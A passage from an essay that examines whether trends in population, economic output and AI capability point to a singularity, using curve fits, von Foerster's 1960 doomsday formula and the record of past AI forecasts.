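Modis bases his forecast on a general claim that natural growth never stays exponential and always turns out to be an S-curve. The lily pads fit this pattern, since they stop spreading when they have filled the lake. The claim is hard to dispute over the very long run, because any physical quantity must meet some limit. But a forecaster needs to know how soon the limit will show in the data.

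The logistic curve is x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − m))), where M is the ceiling, m the date of the midpoint and a the initial growth rate. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is close to the exponential M · e^(a(t − m)). Let p be the share of the ceiling that growth has reached. Dividing the exponential by the logistic shows that the exponential is higher by a fraction p / (1 − p). This gap is about 1 percent when growth has reached 1 percent of the ceiling, 11 percent at 10 percent of the ceiling, a third at a quarter of the ceiling, and 100 percent at the midpoint. The logistic curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling a little over three doubling times before its midpoint, and even there, measurements that scatter by 20 percent would hide the difference.

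Modis holds that nobody can confuse an S-curve with an exponential once they differ by 15 percent. The S-curve has by then reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so he infers that the ceiling is only about seven times the level at Kurzweil's knee. But this assumes what he wants to show, because he has defined the knee as the moment when the curves part. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling could be ten or a million times higher than its current level. He adds that no process below a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society, comparing it to a seedling that a rabbit may eat. He gives little reason to think that a rule that may hold for trees also applies to computing.

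His own forecasts had mixed results. He fitted a logistic curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 that levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths, and data from the following decade matched it. He put the ceiling for internet use at 72 percent of the population in the United States and thought the European Union would not go much above 67 percent, but well over 80 percent of people in both places are now online. He also fitted two S-curves to world population. The one based on the years since 1900 stays below ten billion up to 2100, while the one based on the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion.

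Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why such fits go wrong. The logistic law is y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where k is the growth rate and L is now the ceiling. While y is small, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so early data fix k but carry almost no information about L. Late data do the reverse. With another kind of S-curve, where growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling, even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before growth slows could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

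Software will still fit an S-curve to early data, but Sandberg and colleagues find that such fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One forecast from July 2020 had the covid pandemic peaking that October with about 14 million infections in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. The handbook *Forecasting* (2020), which describes a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data, also warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Reporting the uncertainty accurately partly helps. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), the ceiling estimated from early data has an extremely wide confidence region.

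People who extrapolate S-curves have their own "mirage", in which the slowdown is always just about to begin. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is an example from AI. It uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR had found that these horizons doubled every seven months, and that an exponential fitted them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the fifteen leading models up to November 2025 and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

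Their curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They grant that the comparison is unfair, because METR fitted logarithms and they fitted raw values, where the newest and largest numbers dominate. They also say that data alone cannot rule out either shape. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, whereas eleven more months on METR's original trend would nearly triple the time horizon. METR's plot was still rising exponentially when it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, although *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses the plot and criticises it on other grounds. The continued rise counts heavily against a midpoint in June 2025, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the same points.

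Ge and colleagues' more useful point is that if overall ability is the product of several technologies, each on its own S-curve and each starting after the last, it grows roughly exponentially until the final midpoint and then levels off. In their account, larger models and more data drove the earlier growth, and training models to reason step by step took over in late 2024. Kurzweil also describes one S-curve taking over from another, and he expects this to go on for a very long time. Modis thinks the whole series lies under a larger S-curve that must also flatten. The series looks the same while it is under way in either case, so the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of that size will come. As Ge and colleagues say, only knowledge of the field can answer that.

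### A date to the millisecond

In February 2026, a half-joking blog post by Cam Pedersen (2026), *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, tested hyperbolas in the same way. Pedersen fitted the formula k / (T − t) + c to five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the number of tokens (pieces of text) per dollar, the interval between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. He got a date in 2034, specified to the millisecond, and posted a countdown.

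The post's method is more careful than its tone. When Pedersen looked for the single T that best fitted all five measures, he always got the latest date he had allowed the computer to try. This is because k / (T − t) is almost exactly k/T + (k/T²) · t, a straight line, when T is very far off. If the data do not curve upwards, the best-fitting T moves towards infinity and the search stops at its last permitted date. He therefore checked each measure separately for a finite T that fitted better than the dates on either side of it. Only the count of papers had one. The Copilot series had two data points, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points perfectly. The exam scores had no influence on the predicted date, so it did not change when Pedersen corrected three scores that a reader had found to be wrong.

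He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The fits do not support the first claim. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth. The exam scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they could not have curved towards infinity however fast the machines improved.

The count of papers is also weaker evidence than he suggests. Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line, not with an exponential, which also curves upwards. A quantity that doubles every year might stand at 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The hyperbola 12 / (4 − t) − 2 passes through all three points and reaches infinity in year 4. It predicts 10 for year 3, but the quantity will stand at 8. Refitting the hyperbola to the latest three points each year moves the infinity to year 5, then to year 6, and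 so on, always two years after the latest point.

This is exactly Kelly's mirage, and it comes from fitting a hyperbola to exponential growth. It also suggests a test that needs no theory of AI, which is to refit the curve each year to an equally long stretch of recent data. If the count of papers is growing hyperbolically, next year's fit will still give 2034, but if the growth is exponential, the date will move to 2035.

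## What happened to the singularity that was dated to November 2026?

In November 1960, *Science* published a formula for world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted the formula to about two thousand years of population estimates. A month before the date, about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Yet the formula had worked well for decades, and it rested on a feedback loop much like the one people now expect in AI.

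### The formula and the loop behind it

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. If each additional animal lowers the growth rate by the same amount, the population follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies in milk bottles roughly do. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger coalition could cope better with natural hazards and improve its own living conditions, so the growth rate would rise as the population grew.

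They wrote growth as dN/dt = a · N, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate, and let the rate rise with the number: a = a₀ · N^(1/k). The solution is N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They then collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the constants that fitted best. The result was

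N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost the simple hyperbola.

The date had a stated uncertainty of plus or minus 5.5 years, so naming a day was showmanship. The day was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. He wanted to draw attention to the need for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that humanity was originally going to "choke" to death that day, rather than be squeezed to death as in the published version.

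According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times. If that is right, successive observers would have closed in on one date, which bears directly on Kelly's story about Benjamin Franklin's chart.

The early data are too poor to support the claim about Charlemagne. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while the estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 170 to 400 million. Nautilus describes a recent essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who adds that someone extrapolating in 200 BCE from the growth since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International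 Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, says the formula fits the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. That period still includes Napoleon's time, and three and a half centuries is a long time for growth to keep accelerating along one curve.

### The forecast against the record

The population figures below are a common historical estimate for 1900 and rounded United Nations figures for the later years.

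| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.65 | 10% too low |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% too low |
| 1993 | 5.47 | 5.6 | 2% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

The formula predicted world population reasonably well for more than thirty years after publication. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population began to fall behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The population fell behind so gradually that a small revision of the population estimates moves the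 crossing point by a year or two.

But the loop had begun to fail much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963. The formula predicted only 1.55 percent for that year, so the population pulled ahead of the curve, and by the mid-1970s it was about 13 percent above it. By 1980 the formula required 2.1 percent a year, but actual growth had dropped to about 1.8 percent, and the population lost its lead over the next decade or so. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was indeed still ahead that year, but it had been growing more slowly than the formula required for about a decade.

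The growth rate was therefore a better guide than total population to whether the acceleration was continuing, because the total kept matching the forecast for thirty years after the growth rate had peaked.

Refitting the curve to newer data also counts against the hyperbola. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula to fit more recent figures and suggests that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well. The fit is judged by eye, but it would move the date more than seventy years later than the 1960 prediction, which means the date has receded about as fast as time has passed.

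Population growth has been slower than exponential since the 1960s. Steady growth of 2 percent a year from three billion people in 1960 would have led to about 11 billion in 2026, well above the actual figure. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* describes the 1960 model as exponential, which understates the growth it predicted.

### What broke the loop

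The paper drew angry letters. Mathematicians and demographers called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. MacEachern reports that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal of one letter, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when the letter turned out to be a joke. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the critics' main point was that practical limits restrict how fast people can multiply.

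This is correct, and by our estimate the limit would have mattered soon after 2000. The Hutterites, a North American farming sect whose families had about ten children each, grew by roughly 4 percent a year in the first half of the twentieth century, among the fastest natural growth on record. The formula requires 4 percent in 2002 and 10 percent in 2017, so the population would have left the curve even if the whole world had lived like the Hutterites. It actually left the curve earlier, for another reason.

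The economist and demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population boom came from falling death rates, especially among small children, and not from women having many more babies. Death rates fell as sanitation and nutrition improved and the germ theory of disease spread. But they can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes Ediev as saying that surveys find people almost everywhere want about two children. Humanity therefore seems to have had a built-in peoplo-stat.

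Spears concludes that there was "never, even at that time, any reason" to expect growth to keep accelerating. Ediev thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback in which larger populations produce more knowledge, which improves survival and so allows further growth. The two views can be reconciled. Germ theory and sanitation are ideas that people had to come up with, and they increased the population by lowering mortality. That mechanism also explains why ideas could not keep increasing the population indefinitely.

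Policy was not the main cause of the slowdown, although the 1960 paper had called for lower birth rates. China's one-child policy began in 1979 and India's forced sterilisation campaign ran from 1975 to 1977, but the growth rate had peaked over a decade earlier. Spears says that birth rates would probably have fallen without such measures.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster's formula doesn't include technology, only a growth rate that rises with population. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used technology to explain why the rate would rise. He started from the fact that using an idea doesn't use it up, so a better plough design can help a thousand farmers as much as one. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

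In the simplest version of the model, output depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Output per person is then A / p^(1−α), which falls as more people share the land. Kremer next adopted Malthus's assumption that population grows whenever people have more than they need to subsist, until the surplus is gone. The population is therefore always as large as technology allows. If α is one half, doubling the level of technology lets the population quadruple. Finally, Kremer assumed that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of potential inventors, g · p. Together, these assumptions give a population growth rate of g · p / (1 − α), which is proportional to the population itself, so the population grows hyperbolically.

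Kremer tested the model on estimates going back a million years and found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for most of that time. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had begun with the most people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had lost or never acquired some of the tools that Australians used, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and they differed in other important ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

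Kremer's model also responds to a shock differently from von Foerster's. In the 1960 formula, growth depends only on population, so a plague that killed a fifth of the world's people in 1350 would lengthen the time left before population becomes infinite by a quarter, or about 170 years. In Kremer's model, the survivors still know how to farm and have more land each, so their incomes rise and the population grows back to the level that technology supports. The only lasting loss is the ideas that the missing people would have had. Wages did rise in Europe after the Black Death, and the population eventually recovered, which suggests that knowledge made growth much more resilient than a formula based on population alone implies.

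Kremer's full model also includes the effect of income on population growth, which von Foerster's left out. Growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are richer, so the model predicts a long acceleration followed by a slowdown, and population never becomes infinite.

### One curve or a few separate jumps?

World output is population multiplied by income per person. While incomes stayed near subsistence, output grew roughly in line with population, but from about the nineteenth century incomes rose as well. A second literature concerns whether output has followed its own hyperbola.

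In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with a sequence of exponential growth modes. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Each mode was very roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern held again, output in the next mode would double in days or weeks, and that mode might begin within a century. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, which seems right, since it extrapolates from only two transitions.

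In 2020 David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful case for a single accelerating curve. Earlier researchers had treated deviations from the curve as measurement errors. Roodman built randomness into growth, so that a bad century leaves the world economy poorer and the next century starts from that lower level. His model uses each data point to predict a probability distribution for the next. When he fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, most observations fell close to the middle of their predicted distributions. When he ran the model forward, it predicted that output would almost certainly explode to infinity, with a median date of 2047.

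Roodman did not mean for anyone to plan around that date. He acknowledged that infinite output contradicts physics and that the richest countries have grown steadily for well over a century, with little sign of acceleration. When he added depletable natural resources to his model, the explosion could turn into a collapse. He concluded that the human economy is probably unstable over the long run, and that steady growth is the outcome hardest to explain in theory.

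Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objected in the same year that the data are not good enough to tell whether growth followed a curve like Roodman's or steps like Hanson's. Growth is clearly much faster now than in the Stone Age, but to tell the two apart we need to know whether it was also speeding up between the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, and the figures for that period are largely guesses. The Census Bureau's collection puts world population at 170 to 400 million in the year 1 and 254 to 345 million in the year 1000. The population might therefore have doubled over that millennium or shrunk by more than a third, and that range is too wide to show a gentle acceleration.

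Most of the support for a hyperbola fitted to the whole series comes from the last few centuries, where the data are good and growth did accelerate. But a single industrial revolution that took two or three centuries to spread around the world would produce the same rise. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also treats the industrial revolution as a distinct event. He dates it to about 1700 and says the world economy then entered a "growth spiral". His date depends on assuming that humanity had to pass exactly six unlikely steps in sequence, so it is hardly independent evidence for the jumps.

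Garfinkel's objection weakens any forecast based on the shape of the curve, including Roodman's date of 2047. It weakens Kremer's loop much less, because larger populations could have produced more ideas even if growth came in bursts. Anyone who uses history as a guide to AI therefore has to rely mostly on that mechanism.

### How the singularity was cancelled

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with Paul Christiano, wrote that the singularity had been cancelled. He graphed how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling time was on a trend to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by almost 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 3 percent a year in the following decades.

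On his reading, growth had always depended on turning wealth into more people. Better farming fed more people, some of whom invented still better farming. During the industrial revolution, output began to grow faster than the population could, so families became richer, and later they chose to have fewer children. Machines could replace many of the missing workers, so output kept growing, but they could not invent better machines. Because the number of inventors was no longer accelerating, technology stopped accelerating too.

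Alexander presented this as speculative, and parts of it are shaky. His claim that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman economist would also have extrapolated to about the twenty-first century conflicts with Birchenall's example from 200 BCE, and it relies on the same poor data that Garfinkel criticised. Growing wealth also kept adding researchers after 1960, because richer countries sent more people to university. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. So wealth's effect on the number of researchers weakened but did not disappear, and new ideas became harder to find.

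Even so, the core of the account fits the population record well. Growth accelerated for centuries because each step in a loop fed the next, and the acceleration ended when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. No famine or other catastrophe ended it, and food production kept improving. This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's view that the approach of a threshold is an artefact of how people draw charts, because the population's doubling time really was shrinking. It is an equal problem for anyone who extends such a curve without asking what sustains it. Birchenall applies the same caution to AI in Tiroler Tageszeitung, where he says that the present rates of progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to growth that accelerates forever.

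### What it would take for AI to restore it

Alexander thought AI could restore the broken link, because money could buy systems that do research. A richer world would buy more of them, and their discoveries would make it richer still. Acceleration could then resume even if no system were much smarter than a person.

This requires AI systems that can replace researchers. A tool that makes every scientist three times as productive triples the pace of discovery once, after which the pace again depends on the number of scientists. The result is largely the same if AI does nearly all of the work, but one necessary part, such as clinical trials, continues at human speed. More money must also buy more research. If a tenfold increase in spending mainly raised the price of chips and electricity, the workforce would grow far less than the budget.

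Whether progress speeds up also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that a doubling of technology doubles the world's output, and that the world spends the proceeds on twice as many AI researchers. If the next 1 percent improvement now takes one and a half times as much work as before, progress speeds up by a third. If it takes three times as much, progress slows by a third, and the loop fades even though the workforce keeps growing. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, in the American economy as a whole, the same percentage improvement takes about eight times as much work after each doubling of technology.

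By that figure, doubling the workforce would be far from enough. But in an economy where machines build other machines, the owners can reinvest the output in more machines without waiting for better technology. The workforce could then grow much faster than technology improves, until the economy ran short of something machines cannot make, such as land or minerals. The returns to AI research might also be quite different from the average for the economy.

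Finally, people must keep choosing to spend the proceeds on more research. In the twentieth century, richer parents could have had more children than their grandparents did, but most chose to have fewer, and billions of these uncoordinated decisions ended the population explosion. A much smaller group of companies, investors and governments makes the decisions about AI. Competition may make them less likely to gradually change their minds as parents did, but because there are so few of them, a deliberate change could take effect much faster.

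## What do past false alarms tell us about the present one?

People put dates on a coming threshold both before and after von Foerster, and none of the dates that have passed so far brought one. That record is a large part of why Kelly's title is persuasive. But the record is patchier than it looks, and even a perfect run of false alarms is rather weak evidence about an event that can happen only once.

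### The dates

Henry Adams, an American historian, used square roots to predict when human thought would reach its limit. He finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, and his brother published it after Adams's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams believed that thought passes through phases, much as ice turns into water and then into steam. A religious phase had lasted until about 1600, and a mechanical phase ran from Galileo to the dynamo. By a loose analogy with electricity, he supposed that the length of each phase is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, so an electric phase would last about seventeen and a half, until 1917. A final "Ethereal" phase would last about four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year ...". Adams also tried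 extending the mechanical phase by a century, to 400 years. The later phases then last 20 years and about four and a half, and the limit arrives in about 2025.

The rule behind that second date is meaningless, although the date may look uncanny in 2026, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would have lasted five years and ended before Adams wrote. In centuries, the square root of 3 is 1.73, which puts the end of the same phase in 2073. The series also never reaches an end date. Continued in years, the phases last 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then approach one year each for ever. The forecast therefore only places the end a little over twenty years after the mechanical phase closes, and Adams assumed that it was closing in his own time. Anyone who assumed the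 same in 2000 would also have found the limit a generation ahead, as we would expect from Kelly's argument.

Adams offered his dates as a first attempt for some future physicist to improve, and he thought the series might end in "an indefinitely long stationary period".

Good also gave more than one date. In a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced four of Good's forecasts and several by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to the original texts. The table lists them with the other dated forecasts.

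| Forecast | What it predicted | Date | Years ahead | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches its limit | 1921, or about 2025 | 12, or about 116 | Both dates have passed |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | 13 to 30 | Passed |
| Good, 1962 | An explosive development of science | 1978 | 16 | Passed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By the end of the century | Up to 35 | Passed |
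| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Perhaps 30 | Passed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 | Passed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 40 | Open |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's best guess moved from 1978 to 1994, or two years later for every year that passed. The table doesn't show all his hedging, though. His 1959 estimate applied only if somebody built such a machine within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", and that wider prediction remains open until 2059. Calling his forecasts alarms is also a stretch, because he opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

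Some of the most quoted failed predictions look different in context. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser shows that, in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would educate itself to genius level within a few months. Minsky denied having said it, and the article's accuracy is open to doubt because it also calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

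The famous forecasters were also more hopeful than their colleagues. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Only 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50 years, until after 2022. He also finds that the second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs with a narrow skill. So it hardly counts as a false alarm about superhuman intelligence.

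Many old statements cannot be counted as false alarms, because nobody can say whether they failed. In a 1951 passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", but he did not say when it would start. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much, partly because so many were too vague to grade.

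### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Their collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, included 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way.

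Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, the Maes–Garreau law, which Kelly formulated in 2007. It holds that people predict the decisive technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Their data better fit the explanation that forecasters favor dates about twenty years away, which are close enough to make their work seem relevant but far enough that a failed prediction won't embarrass them until late in their careers.

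The comparison between experts and everyone else was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the "expert authority" column for a list of experts, but it recorded how somebody had arrived at a prediction. Good and Kurzweil were counted on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions with proper groups. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54 percent of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else.

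The cluster therefore survived the correction, but it is strongest among people who chose to work on general intelligence or to write about the future, and people who expect a technology soon are more likely to make that choice. The predictions are also not independent. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70 percent of the forecasts in a version of this collection come from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

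A forecast that stays twenty years ahead is not necessarily wrong. Suppose the breakthrough has a 3.4 percent chance of coming each year. Until it comes, the chance of it arriving within the next twenty years is always about one half, so "about twenty years" would have been the correct median estimate in 1960, 1980 and 2000. Sixty years without a breakthrough would have a one in eight chance, so the long wait is some evidence against a forecaster who gave that estimate, and much stronger evidence against one who was sure the breakthrough would come within twenty years.

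### A century of technological apocalypses

Palladium's 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* covers all the technologies that people have expected to destroy civilisation, not just AI. People earlier made this prediction about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and civilisation has so far survived. The essay concludes that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply, but adds that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately from the trend.

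Palladium's history of such fears does not fit Kelly's "always". It finds no popular fear of this kind during the early industrial revolution. Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot-air balloons and realised that air power would transform war, but he hoped this would persuade rulers that war was foolish. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, but the public took little notice. The first popular fear of a technological apocalypse came after 1918, when people worried that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), for example, poison gas kills the entire population of Europe. The fear led statesmen to found the League of Nations and to limit their navies by treaty. If this history is right, popular alarm of this sort is only about a century old, and there have been perhaps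 half a dozen cases.

The fear of new weapons has so far proved only partly a false alarm. The mining engineer T. A. Rickard warned in 1932, without naming any particular weapon, that civilisation might perish by the forces it had created. Thirteen years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. People like Rickard were right about where the technology was heading, but civilisation has survived so far. AI research could likewise begin to accelerate itself without destroying anything, so a list of disasters that never came is weak evidence about whether a technological threshold is near.

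A list of failed predictions of human extinction is also biased, because nobody would be left to add a correct one. This bias matters less for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which people might well survive and write about. A warning can look just like a false alarm afterwards if people heeded it and prevented the disaster.

### Errors in the other direction

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read a report of the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons. Nine years later, in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

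Rutherford had good evidence for doubting atomic power in 1933. When physicists fired particles at atoms to transform them, nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. But those experiments contained no feedback loop, so repeating them could not have shown what a loop would do. He could also have pointed to a record of false alarms, because writers such as Frederick Soddy and H. G. Wells had been predicting atomic power since before the First World War and it had not come.

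Experts have made similar mistakes about AI. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most of them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares expert forecasts of AI milestones with the years machines reached them. Machines could write simple sorting programs in Python by 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and give good answers to open-ended factual questions by 2022, four years early. But they still could not fold laundry as well as the best humans, which experts had expected by mid-2021, or beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, expected by 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a good forecasting record, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

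In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought it was a bad bet, but admits he was wrong and says it succeeded more than he could have imagined. His examples are people who became prominent, so we can't infer from them how often such bets succeed. Progress can also beat expectations without becoming self-sustaining. Still, a forecaster who corrected only for past overconfidence would have done badly on language models.

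### Ten false alarms and an eleventh

Suppose there have been ten alarms, all of them false. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, after s real alarms out of n, the probability that the next alarm is real is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The rule assumes that every alarm has the same unknown chance of being real, and that we start out regarding every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. With no real alarms out of ten, the probability is 1/12, or about 8 percent.

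An 8 percent chance of an intelligence explosion would not be reassuring. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next ten alarms is real is 10/21, or nearly half. The estimate also depends on which alarms we count. If we treat Good's dates as a single alarm and leave out pollution and overpopulation, there might be only four alarms, and the rule gives 17 percent. If we use the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala, it gives 6 percent.

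A bigger problem is that the rule treats all alarms alike. It gives the same chance to a square-root rule about the ages of thought, a curve fitted to birth and death rates, and a forecast about software that helps write its successor. If we know anything that distinguishes these cases, the 8 percent is only a starting point.

The rule also does not account for the fact that, until someone first crosses a threshold, every announcement of the crossing must be false. Adams wrote that the change in thought he dated to 1600 had seemed to be "touched again and again" in Athens, Alexandria and Constantinople. Whatever we think of his phases, a well-read sceptic in 1590 could have listed all those false starts. Someone who expects no threshold ever and someone who expects the eleventh alarm to be real both predict that the first ten will be false, so we cannot use the record to decide which of them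 is right.

People who thought the threshold could have come at any of the earlier alarms should now be less confident that there is one. Suppose a lost letter has an even chance of being in a desk with twenty drawers and, if it is there, is equally likely to be in any drawer. If we open ten drawers and find nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 30, because there are only ten drawers left where it could be. In the same way, ten false alarms could make a threshold less likely overall and yet make the eleventh alarm more likely to be real.

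This result holds only if the desk has a fixed number of drawers. If the alarms could go on forever, each with the same chance of being right, as Laplace's rule assumes, every failure would make the next alarm less credible. AI resembles the desk only to the extent that each alarm comes at a higher level of ability than the last, leaving fewer levels below the one the feedback loop requires.

### What today's evidence would have to show

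Laplace's 1 in 12 means that among 1,200 alarms like the present one, 100 would be real and 1,100 false. Imagine some kind of evidence that appears in 80 of the 100 real cases. How far it should move us depends on how often it appears in the false ones. (The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.)

| Share of false alarms that show the evidence | Real and false alarms that show it | Chance that an alarm with this evidence is real |
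|---|---|---|
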